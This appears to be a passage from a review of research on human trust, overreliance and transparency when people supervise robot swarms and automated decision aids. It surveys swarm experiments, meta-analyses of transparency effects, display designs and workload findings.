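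Even a swarm's success can be hard to see. In 2018, Nam, Li and colleagues had people supervise a flocking swarm that searched for targets. The swarm's heading was chosen by the operator, by a search algorithm, or by both in turn, with control changing hands when performance declined. A later paper on these three kinds of control, *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, reports that people tended to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics because they could not clearly perceive its performance. People might therefore rely too much on a swarm that flies in neat formation over ground it has already searched, and too little on a ragged swarm that is searching productively.

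Experiments have had conflicting results on whether people rely less on a swarm when some of its robots are faulty. *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that degraded robots changed people's trust in a swarm or their reliance on it. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) found that people were less willing to rely on a swarm with more degraded robots, even after allowing for how well the swarm performed. A swarm can often pass the work of failed robots to others. If it still performs as well as before, people who reject its advice because some robots look broken are under-relying on it.

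Earlier experiments with two drones showed that distrust of one can spread to the other. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports the same effect in pilots, but also reports that experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. To do this, a pilot must follow each drone separately, which becomes harder as the number of drones grows.

An operator must also notice that a robot has failed. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes a way to measure this, in which people report the colour of a drone that has disappeared from a swarm of changing size. If people doing this task also had to decide whether to follow the swarm's advice, researchers could distinguish operators who missed a fault from those who saw it and relied on the swarm anyway.

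### Swarms that were right 70% or 90% of the time

Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass published two experiments on swarm advice in 2020, each with 32 participants. In one, participants supervised a swarm of drones on foraging missions to find and collect targets. The swarm used its sensor data to recommend whether to collect each possible target, and the participant decided whether to follow its advice. When the swarm was more reliable, participants accepted more of its correct recommendations and rejected fewer of its wrong ones. Reliability had no significant effect on how quickly they responded.

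The other experiment varied the aid's reliability (70% or 90%) and whether the aid was transparent. According to the summary by Gegoff and colleagues, higher reliability increased trust, correct acceptances, overreliance and the acceptance of advice without checking it. Transparency also increased trust, but made people use the advice more accurately.

Signal detection theory shows how reliability could increase both correct acceptance and overreliance without changing how well people tell right advice from wrong. Suppose operators accept 85% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong advice from a 70% reliable swarm, but 93% and 40% from a 90% reliable one. Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.7 in both cases, while the criterion falls from about −0.2 to −0.6, meaning that operators accept advice more readily.

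Transparency did not interact with reliability on any measure, so its effects did not differ detectably between the 70% and 90% reliable swarms. For example, if transparency raised correct rejections by 15 percentage points with both swarms, the rate might rise from 60% to 75% with the less reliable swarm and from 45% to 60% with the more reliable one. Operators would catch more errors with both swarms, but their rate would still be 15 points lower with the more reliable one. With 32 participants, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest interaction like the one Gegoff and colleagues found with pairs of vehicles.

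The swarm researchers also distinguished trust based on reliability from trust based on transparency. Both were associated with more reliance and faster responses, but people with more reliability-based trust rejected fewer wrong recommendations, while those with more transparency-based trust rejected more. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, a study of teams of two people and an agent, cites the experiment and adds that reliability-based trust increased reliance more than transparency-based trust did.

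One explanation is that an operator who trusts a swarm because of its record has little reason to question its recommendations, while one who trusts it because the display shows the basis for its advice can see when that basis is weak. Two operators could then report the same high trust on a questionnaire, although one is much more likely to catch a mistake.

### Does trust carry the effect of reliability?

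A reliable swarm might increase reliance by increasing trust, or people might follow its advice more often for other reasons. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass used the foraging experiment to examine this question with a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of one thing on another into a part that runs through a third and a part that does not. In its simplest form, the analysis estimates two equations:

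trust = constant + a × reliability

acceptance = constant + c′ × reliability + b × trust.

The indirect effect of reliability on acceptance, through trust, is a × b, and the direct effect is c′. Suppose an increase in reliability from 70% to 90% raises acceptance by 12 percentage points and trust by 1 point on a seven-point scale (a = 1). If each extra point of trust goes with 8 more percentage points of acceptance when reliability stays the same (b = 8), trust accounts for 8 of the 12 points and the direct effect is the other 4 (c′ = 4).

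The researchers found that trust was a significant mediator and concluded that it partly predicts reliance and is more than a by-product of the interaction. They compared each person's behaviour at different levels of reliability, which limits the influence of stable differences between people.

The weak point is b, the effect of trust on acceptance. The researchers controlled reliability, so they could measure how changing it affected trust and acceptance, but they did not control trust separately. Participants might remember how often the swarm has been right and use that memory both to decide whether to accept its advice and to fill in the trust questionnaire. Trust ratings would then predict acceptance, and the analysis would show mediation, even if changing trust by itself had no effect on acceptance. Acceptance could also affect trust, if people who accept advice and see it succeed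 come to trust the swarm more.

Changing operators' trust while keeping the swarm's reliability constant would give stronger evidence. Clare, Cummings and Repenning did something similar by priming operators to trust a scheduler more or less. Using that method with a swarm could show whether operators primed to have more trust accept more of the same recommendations. However, the priming might also change something else, such as how carefully people look at the screen.

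Evidence that trust mediates the overall rate of reliance also does not show whether trust improves decisions. Acceptance should rise with reliability, since an operator who never made a mistake would accept 70 of every 100 recommendations from a 70% reliable swarm and 90 from a 90% reliable one. To find out whether trust leads to overreliance, researchers would need to run the mediation analysis separately for right and wrong recommendations.

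### Showing every drone or summarising the group

Operators can judge a swarm only from what the display shows them. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists displays that show individual robots, sub-teams or areas. It also lists measures of how well a swarm is aligned, grouped or covering the ground. Roundtree and her co-authors compared a display of individual drones with a summary display. Twenty-eight people used each display to supervise four groups of 200 simulated drones. The drones searched a city for sites with values from 67 to 100, and each group had to choose the best site within 500 metres, move there and choose again.

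The groups could choose sites by themselves, in a process modelled on how honeybees look for a new nest. Drones that found a good site returned to their hub and recruited others. Once 30% of a group supported a site, the group committed to it, and at 50% it moved there. The operator could add ten supporters to a site, tell a group to abandon a site, or order it to move to any site with at least 30% support.

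The first display showed each drone as a dot whose colour indicated whether it was uncommitted, in favour of a site, or committed to one. The second replaced the dots with one icon per group, divided into four quarters, each brightening as more drones entered the state it represented. Its site icons showed each site's value and level of support. In both displays, people could open windows with exact figures.

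| | Individual drones | Summary | No operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen | 75% | 88% | 74–75% |
| Best site chosen, hard missions | 66% | 81% | 62–64% |
| Time per decision | 4.3 min | 4.0 min | 4.8 min |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 65% | 90% | – |
| Overall workload out of 100 | 62 | 57 | – |
| Best site abandoned | 32% | 44% | – |

The last column comes from simulations in which the groups worked alone. Operators who saw every drone chose the best site hardly more often than the groups did alone, although they were faster. Operators with the summary display chose it about 14 percentage points more often than the groups did alone. They also understood the situation better, correctly answering 88% of questions about what the drones were doing, compared with 72% for those who saw every drone.

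The summary display improved some results, but people who used it reported significantly higher mental demand. They also abandoned the best site more often, though this difference was not significant. Abandoning the best site looks like under-reliance, because it overrides a swarm that may have been heading for the right choice. But some of these commands may have been sensible, because operators also had to stop two groups from moving to the same site.

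People with the summary display clicked on sites to issue commands 186 times on average, compared with 98 for those without it, although the researchers report no significant difference. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that these operators may have wanted more control because they trusted the groups less or misunderstood them. The experiment did not measure trust, so it cannot test whether lower trust was the reason. The groups made better choices with the summary display, which suggests that much of the operators' intervention was useful.

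The two sets of participants came from different universities and used different software and screen sizes, so the display may not explain the whole difference between them. The people with the summary display did not seem more skilled, since they rated themselves lower on video games and scored slightly lower on a mental rotation test. They also kept more of the windows with exact figures open, probably because the icons alone were not informative enough. Sixteen of the 24 questions about the situation depended on information in those windows.

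Stray drones can make a command look as if it has failed, even when the display works normally. When a group moved to a new site, a few drones sometimes got lost and stayed behind. The drones exchanged messages only inside the hub, so the lost ones never received later orders to abandon a site. The display could still report some support for a site after the operator had told the group to abandon it. Roundtree and her co-authors suspect this is why some operators repeated the order, although giving it once was enough. They suggest reporting zero support as soon as the operator gives the order. That would prevent the repeated commands, but it would also hide the lost drones.

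Roundtree and colleagues cite an experiment in which people steering a swarm to a goal and around obstacles did worse with abstract displays that summarized the swarm than with displays of individual robots. In other research, people working with a communication delay performed as well as people without one when they were shown where each robot would be in 20 seconds. The best display may depend on whether the operator has to choose between options for the swarm or guide its exact movement.

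### How trust in a swarm changes during a mission

An operator's trust can rise and fall during a single mission, and a system that could estimate it might know when to show a warning. *A Kalman estimation model of human trust in supervisory control* describes one method, which the researchers tested on data from the 2018 experiment by Nam and colleagues. It borrows the Kalman filter, a technique that engineers use to track a changing quantity from imperfect measurements. A simplified version is

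new trust = expected trust + K × (observed performance − expected trust).

The model starts from the operator's expected trust and corrects it with feedback. K, the weight given to that feedback, is larger when the feedback is more dependable. If expected trust is 70 out of 100 and the swarm's performance then looks like 40, trust falls to 55 when K is 0.5 but only to 67 when K is 0.1.

In a swarm, K could be small because performance is hard to see, so trust would fall slowly after a real fault. People who judge the swarm by its shape would in effect put the wrong observation into the formula, and their trust would depend on how neat the formation looked, regardless of how well the swarm searched.

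The model predicted trust better than several alternatives, including one that infers trust from a network of probabilities. It was tested on existing data from one kind of task, so it may work less well for other swarms. Even accurate predictions of trust would not show whether the trust was deserved, so a system would need a separate estimate of the swarm's reliability to identify overreliance.

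Operators' reliance on an aid may depend on its speed as well as its reliability. *A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* uses data from 33 people who worked with an automated aid while supervising a foraging swarm. In the model, operators weigh the aid's speed against its accuracy when they decide whether to rely on it. An operator short of time might therefore accept a fast aid's advice despite knowing that a slower one makes fewer mistakes. A researcher whose model included only reliability would mistake this choice for overtrust.

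Like some of the single robots described earlier, a swarm can adapt to the operator's trust. In *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, Pang and Liu (2020) developed a controller that adjusts a swarm's movement according to a model of human trust. They simulated eight situations involving faults and ran a study with 50 volunteers. Performance and trust improved. The higher trust may have been justified, since the swarm also performed better, but the result does not show whether people became better at recognising when it was failing.

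### Recent experiments on making swarms understandable

Changing how a swarm moves can make it easier to understand. *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* reports a 2025 experiment with an automated cloakroom, in which 20 novices used a swarm that moved either in a grid or in a looser, more adaptive pattern. The pattern affected how predictable the swarm seemed, but the researchers concluded that performance and reliability mattered more for trust. They kept performance the same in both conditions, so this conclusion rests on what participants reported rather than a comparison of good and bad performance.

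Another approach is to show operators a forecast. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2025) studied predictions that a formal model produces while a swarm is working, in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*. Such forecasts belong to the third SAT level, projected outcomes, and could help operators recognise faults. If a model predicts that a delivery will take ten minutes and half the parcels are still waiting after nine, the operator has a reason to investigate without following each drone. The forecast would give no warning if the model had left out the same fault.

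In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants controlled a helper robot that herded the swarm as a sheepdog herds sheep. They either steered the helper directly or chose from a set of manoeuvres that it carried out automatically. The manoeuvres treated the swarm as a single shape, for instance by driving it forward from behind, so participants did not have to deal with individual robots. Using the manoeuvres reduced workload, and performance varied less with the swarm's behaviour than it did under direct steering.

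When the swarm's robots had only a weak tendency to stay together, the swarm sometimes split into smaller groups. Participants suggested a control that would let them override an automated manoeuvre and steer the helper themselves in such cases. They would still have to recognise whether a split was a problem or the swarm was about to come back together.

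## What reviews across experiments show and how far it transfers

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether showing an aid's reasoning helps people catch its mistakes. Mercado and colleagues found that people rejected more wrong plans when they saw the aid's reasons and uncertainty, but several later experiments with similar tasks found no such gain. To find an overall pattern, some reviewers have counted how many studies found a benefit, and others have averaged the size of the effect.

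### Counting the studies that found a benefit

In 2017, Bhaskara found only five studies that had varied how much an aid explained. Three of them recorded whether people accepted or rejected the aid's recommendations, and only Mercado's reported correct rejections separately. A 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, also of five studies, found emerging evidence that transparency made people use aids more accurately, but more transparency did not consistently improve performance. The review also noted that transparency might increase workload, based on pupil measurements in one study.

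For a broader review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments published in English between 2000 and the first days of 2021. A study qualified if it compared more and less transparent versions of an aid in safety-critical work and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. Of 1,575 papers, 17 qualified, about half of them on military tasks. Studies that measured only trust did not qualify, so the review does not count findings on trust.

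The studies reported their statistics too inconsistently for the reviewers to average the results, so they compared the direction of the findings and grouped the studies by the operator's task.

| Operator's task | Studies | Effect of transparency on performance | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the aid's proposals | 6 | More accurate decisions in three studies, no effect in one; faster responses in two, slower in one, no difference in one | No change found |
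| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better, with one study finding no effect and another mixed results | Lower in three studies, higher in one |
| Only monitor | 6 | Hardly measured | Lower in one study, higher in one, otherwise no change found |

The first row is the most relevant to how people accept and reject advice, but it is based on few experiments. Two of the three that found more accurate decisions used nearly the same task, in which people defended a base with uncrewed vehicles.

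The third involved an aid called "the Recommender", and its task matches that of the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and her colleagues. Van de Merwe and colleagues count it as an improvement in accuracy. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft say that in the 2021 experiment, people with more transparency rejected fewer wrong recommendations. The two accounts may refer to different pairs of displays, since a study with three levels of transparency can show a gain at one step and a loss at the next, which is hidden when the study is counted as a single result.

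Counting significant results also makes it too easy to conclude that transparency adds no workload. If a display raises workload by half a standard deviation, a study comparing two groups of 20 people has only about a one in three chance of detecting the increase. Several such studies could all report "no difference" even though the increase was real. The samples in the review ranged from 10 to 176 people, so the smaller studies in particular provide little evidence about whether a display adds work.

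The evidence is most limited for operators who only monitor. Most studies of these operators did not measure performance, because participants had nothing to do but watch. A supervisor of several robots is in the same position whenever an aid gives no alert, and the reviewed studies provide almost no evidence on whether transparency would help the supervisor notice what the aid missed.

### Average effects when the aid fails

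In a 2023 meta-analysis, Sargent, Walters and Wickens averaged effect sizes across studies and separated routine work from recovery after the aid had failed. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, gives their results for trust, dependence (how often people use an aid when it is available) and errors.

| Effect of adding or increasing transparency | All | Routine work | When the aid fails |
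|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

If these values are standardised differences, as is usual in such analyses, a value of 1 means one standard deviation. In routine work, about 85% of people with the more transparent aid would then make fewer errors than the average person with the less transparent one. When the aid fails, the figure would drop to about 67%, compared with 50% if transparency had no effect. Transparency therefore still helped on average when the aid failed, but less than half as much as in routine work.

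The rise in dependence is harder to interpret. If people can only accept or reject a recommendation, accepting a wrong one is an error, so greater dependence when the aid fails should raise the error rate. But in the pooled results, dependence rose and errors fell. The two averages may come from different sets of studies, or some researchers may have measured dependence over a whole session, not only when the aid failed. The figure of 0.92 is consistent with more overreliance but does not establish it.

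Averaging can also combine errors that a display could reveal with errors that it could not. Short's own two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, illustrate the difference. People decided whether to close a school using an automated snow forecast, and some also saw the raw data behind it. In the first experiment, the forecast erred because weather is hard to predict, so the raw data agreed with it even when it was wrong. In the second, the software miscalculated, and the raw data could reveal the mistake. Short found only a trend for transparency to help more when the forecast was less reliable. The distinction still matters for robots, because a display of the aid's reasoning can reveal a miscalculated travel time but not a roadblock that nobody has reported.

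In another, less favourable analysis, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This result is inconclusive, which is weaker than a finding of no benefit. For example, if ten equally large studies found an average improvement of 0.4 standard deviations, but their results varied around that average with a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.0. That range includes both no effect and a large benefit.

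The later vehicle experiments test overreliance more directly than any of these averages because they counted rejections of wrong advice separately. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues combined six of these experiments and found that fuller displays helped people accept correct advice but did not, on average, help them reject wrong advice. All six used similar tasks, so the result may not hold for other aids. It is still a reason not to assume that the smaller pooled benefit during failures applies to accept-or-reject decisions.

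### Text, symbols and separate displays

The results may conflict partly because researchers presented the information in different ways. In the studies Bhaskara reviewed, a convoy agent explained its advice in a line of text. A ground robot's display used icons. One to three red blocks showed the robot's predicted use of fuel or other resources, and a half-transparent block showed possible extra use. A third aid used text boxes and bar graphs. Each format appeared in a different task, so comparing the results does not show which works best.

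Both text and symbols can add work. In one study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people had to put a simple robot back on course whenever it strayed. More transparency raised their workload scores on a questionnaire, mainly for physical effort. The researchers suspected that these scores reflected the effort of reading more text. In another study, people monitoring a robot looked at the display for longer at a time when it had more symbols. They also understood the situation better, so some of the extra looking was probably useful.

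Graphs don't guarantee better decisions either. Bhaskara describes an experiment in which people chose among three routes for a team of soldiers and a robot, trying to save fuel and battery power. They used less fuel when the aid showed its reasoning. When the aid added a bar graph of how each route would affect the total, they used more fuel than with the reasoning alone, but still less than with the most basic display. Battery use did not differ.

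Where the information appears may matter as much as its format. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear control room operators. In the first two, the operators saw the automation's activity displayed next to the equipment it controlled. They also had dedicated displays for detail and, in some conditions, spoken messages. They reported less workload, responded faster and detected more problems. In the third, an agent ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities. The operators' awareness and workload did not improve, and they detected fewer deviations and verified less information.

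Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch the plant and the agent at once, and the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The kind of automation changed along with the displays, so the placement may not be the cause. A supervisor of several robots could still face the same problem if the map is on one screen and the reasons for each robot's route are on another.

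### Why extra information slows some decisions and speeds up others

Extra information takes time to read, but it can also save time. Roughly,

change in decision time = reading added − working out saved − checking skipped.

The 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues shows the first two terms. People who saw only the aid's final scores had more to verify and were slower than people who saw no analysis. Adding the steps recovered most of the lost time because participants had much less arithmetic to do. In the experiments by Stowers and colleagues, the added statements about projections and uncertainty gave participants more to consider and saved them less work, so they responded more slowly.

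The third term is a problem because people who skip checks can also look efficient. When Loft and colleagues let people verify advice with a calculator, those with a more transparent aid used the calculator less. In another reviewed study, airline pilots handling diversions from the ground also verified an aid's plans less when the aid was more transparent.

In a hypothetical case, two displays each add 3 seconds of reading but make decisions 4 seconds faster overall. The first saves operators 7 seconds of arithmetic, while the second leads them to skip a 7-second check against the map. Average decision times would be identical, and an operator with four robots would welcome either display. Only the rate at which operators reject wrong advice would show which display had made them less careful.

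### Operators with real experience

Twelve of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used students or other laypeople. Four used people the reviewers counted as experts, but in two of those the experts were car drivers. The other two used nuclear operators and airline pilots.

Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, tested a planning aid with ten military helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,486 flight hours. Each pilot managed three drones from a simulated helicopter. During a mission, ground units such as convoys asked to borrow a drone, and the pilot had to fit the request into the plan. The pilots either changed the plan by hand, chose from the aid's unranked list of workable plans, or received its single best plan, which they could modify. The simulation paused without warning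 so that the pilots could mark each drone's position on an empty map, with an area around it to show how unsure they were.

| | By hand | List of plans | One proposed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to handle a request | 25.2 s | 17.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Workload (0 to 6) | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Error in marking drone positions | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |
| Size of the area of uncertainty | 2.48 | 1.97 | 3.23 |

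None of these differences was statistically significant, so they are only suggestive. With a single proposed plan, pilots were fast and found the work easiest, but they had the poorest idea of where their drones were. They also drew larger areas of uncertainty, which suggests they knew this. Roth and Schulte think that pilots who work out a plan remember both the plan and the reasons for it. A pilot who has lost track of the drones would have difficulty judging the next proposal, though the experiment could not test this because it included no deliberately wrong plans.

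Showing Army aviators more information about the automation did not help them. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 aviators worked on four tasks at once while software estimated their workload and took over tasks when the estimate indicated that they needed relief. The display either showed or hid the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, and the software took over either with the aviator's consent or without it.

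Aviators had a higher workload with the transparent display than with the opaque one (p = .002). They also monitored the systems less well, understood the situation less well, and were worse at anticipating what would come next. Transparency did not significantly increase trust (p = .098). Consent had more effect. When aviators could choose whether to hand over a task, they relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time watching tasks it was already doing. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, handovers by consent, and explanations only in selected phases or on request.

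This advice is almost the opposite of van de Merwe and colleagues' conclusion that well-designed transparency should improve performance without adding workload. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the conflict. In the two-plan experiments, the explanation concerned a decision the participant had to make, and studying it was the main job. The aviators had to read about the automation while four other tasks continued. A supervisor of several robots has to do both, deciding on recommendations while other robots keep working. The aviators also did not judge right and wrong recommendations, so their better-calibrated reliance does not show that they would have caught bad advice.

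Students in the vehicle experiments who could request explanations asked for detail in fewer than half of their missions and gained no measurable benefit from having the choice. Experienced operators may know better when to ask.

Selection could also affect how well results from students transfer to military operators. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), transparency helped people with higher attention control use an aid more accurately but did not help those with lower attention control. If military selection favours people who control their attention well, trained operators might gain more from a more transparent display than an average group of students would. The aviators' results suggest that this advantage may not hold when the operator is busy.

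### Two aids at once

Researchers who study transparency usually keep the number of agents fixed. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) varied the number in the first of two experiments in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*. Twelve undergraduates worked with two kinds of software agent. One recommended uncrewed vehicles for missions, much like the aid Bhaskara and colleagues used in 2021. The other kept a ship on its planned path, and the participant had to judge from four readings whether to intervene. Participants monitored either one agent at a time or two together, with the same total number of tasks in both conditions.

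| Average rating | One agent at a time | Two agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 39.8 | 48.3 |
| Situation awareness | 25.0 | 16.6 |
| Feeling out of the loop | 12.7 | 15.9 |

All three differences were significant even though participants had no more tasks to complete, so dividing attention was enough to make the work harder. When participants monitored two agents at once, their awareness was even lower if the agents were of different kinds.

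In the second experiment, 22 undergraduates used displays with and without the agents' reasoning. When the displays showed the reasoning, accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%, workload fell from 42 to 36, and participants rated their awareness higher. Xu and colleagues conclude that transparency is a cost-effective way to help people who work with several agents.

The two experiments do not show whether transparency helps more or less as the number of agents grows, because the researchers varied transparency and the number of agents separately. The benefit could grow because a busier person has more to gain from having reasons set out, or shrink because that person has less time to read them. Tatasciore and Loft found that transparency did not offset the harm from a shorter deadline, which hints that the benefit could shrink. The accuracy figure also combines the two tasks and does not separate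 cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong.

Researchers could answer the question by having the same people supervise one, two and four robots with each display, and recording how often they reject wrong advice. Trust ratings would be especially unhelpful here because extra robots add workload, and a 2025 study by Ku and colleagues, cited by Short, found that trust was a weaker guide to dependence when workload was high.

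### Aids that rarely fail

Experimenters make their aids fail often because they need enough failures to study. The aids in the vehicle experiments were wrong, or gave inaccurate information, in 10% to 35% of missions. If an experiment used an aid that was wrong once in 200 recommendations, as a fielded aid might be, fewer than half of the participants would see a wrong recommendation in 120 missions, and the experimenters could not measure how well each participant rejected them.

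A supervisor with four robots that each need one decision a minute would handle 1,920 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, about 10 of them wrong. If the supervisor rejected 65% of the wrong ones, as participants did with Gegoff and colleagues' 90% reliable aid, three or four would be accepted. If rarer errors made the supervisor less watchful and the rejection rate fell to 30%, about seven would be accepted. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when it needs correcting. Results from an aid that is wrong once in ten recommendations could therefore overstate how alert operators would be with a more reliable one.

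Students in the vehicle experiments also learned after each mission whether the aid had been right, which should have helped them discover its weaknesses, but they had at most a few hundred missions. An operator who works with one aid for years may learn that it always underestimates travel through mud, and no short experiment can reproduce that knowledge.

The aids may also differ. In the vehicle tasks, the aid scored each option by fixed rules, so a display could show the steps behind the score for an operator to retrace. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn that agents built on neural networks are much harder to interpret. Their search ended in January 2021, so none of their 17 studies tested an aid based on a current large language model. Such an aid could explain a plan fluently without the explanation reflecting how it produced the plan. An operator could still check the stated facts against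 the map, but could not find an error by retracing the steps, as participants could with the thunderstorm that the aid had undercounted.
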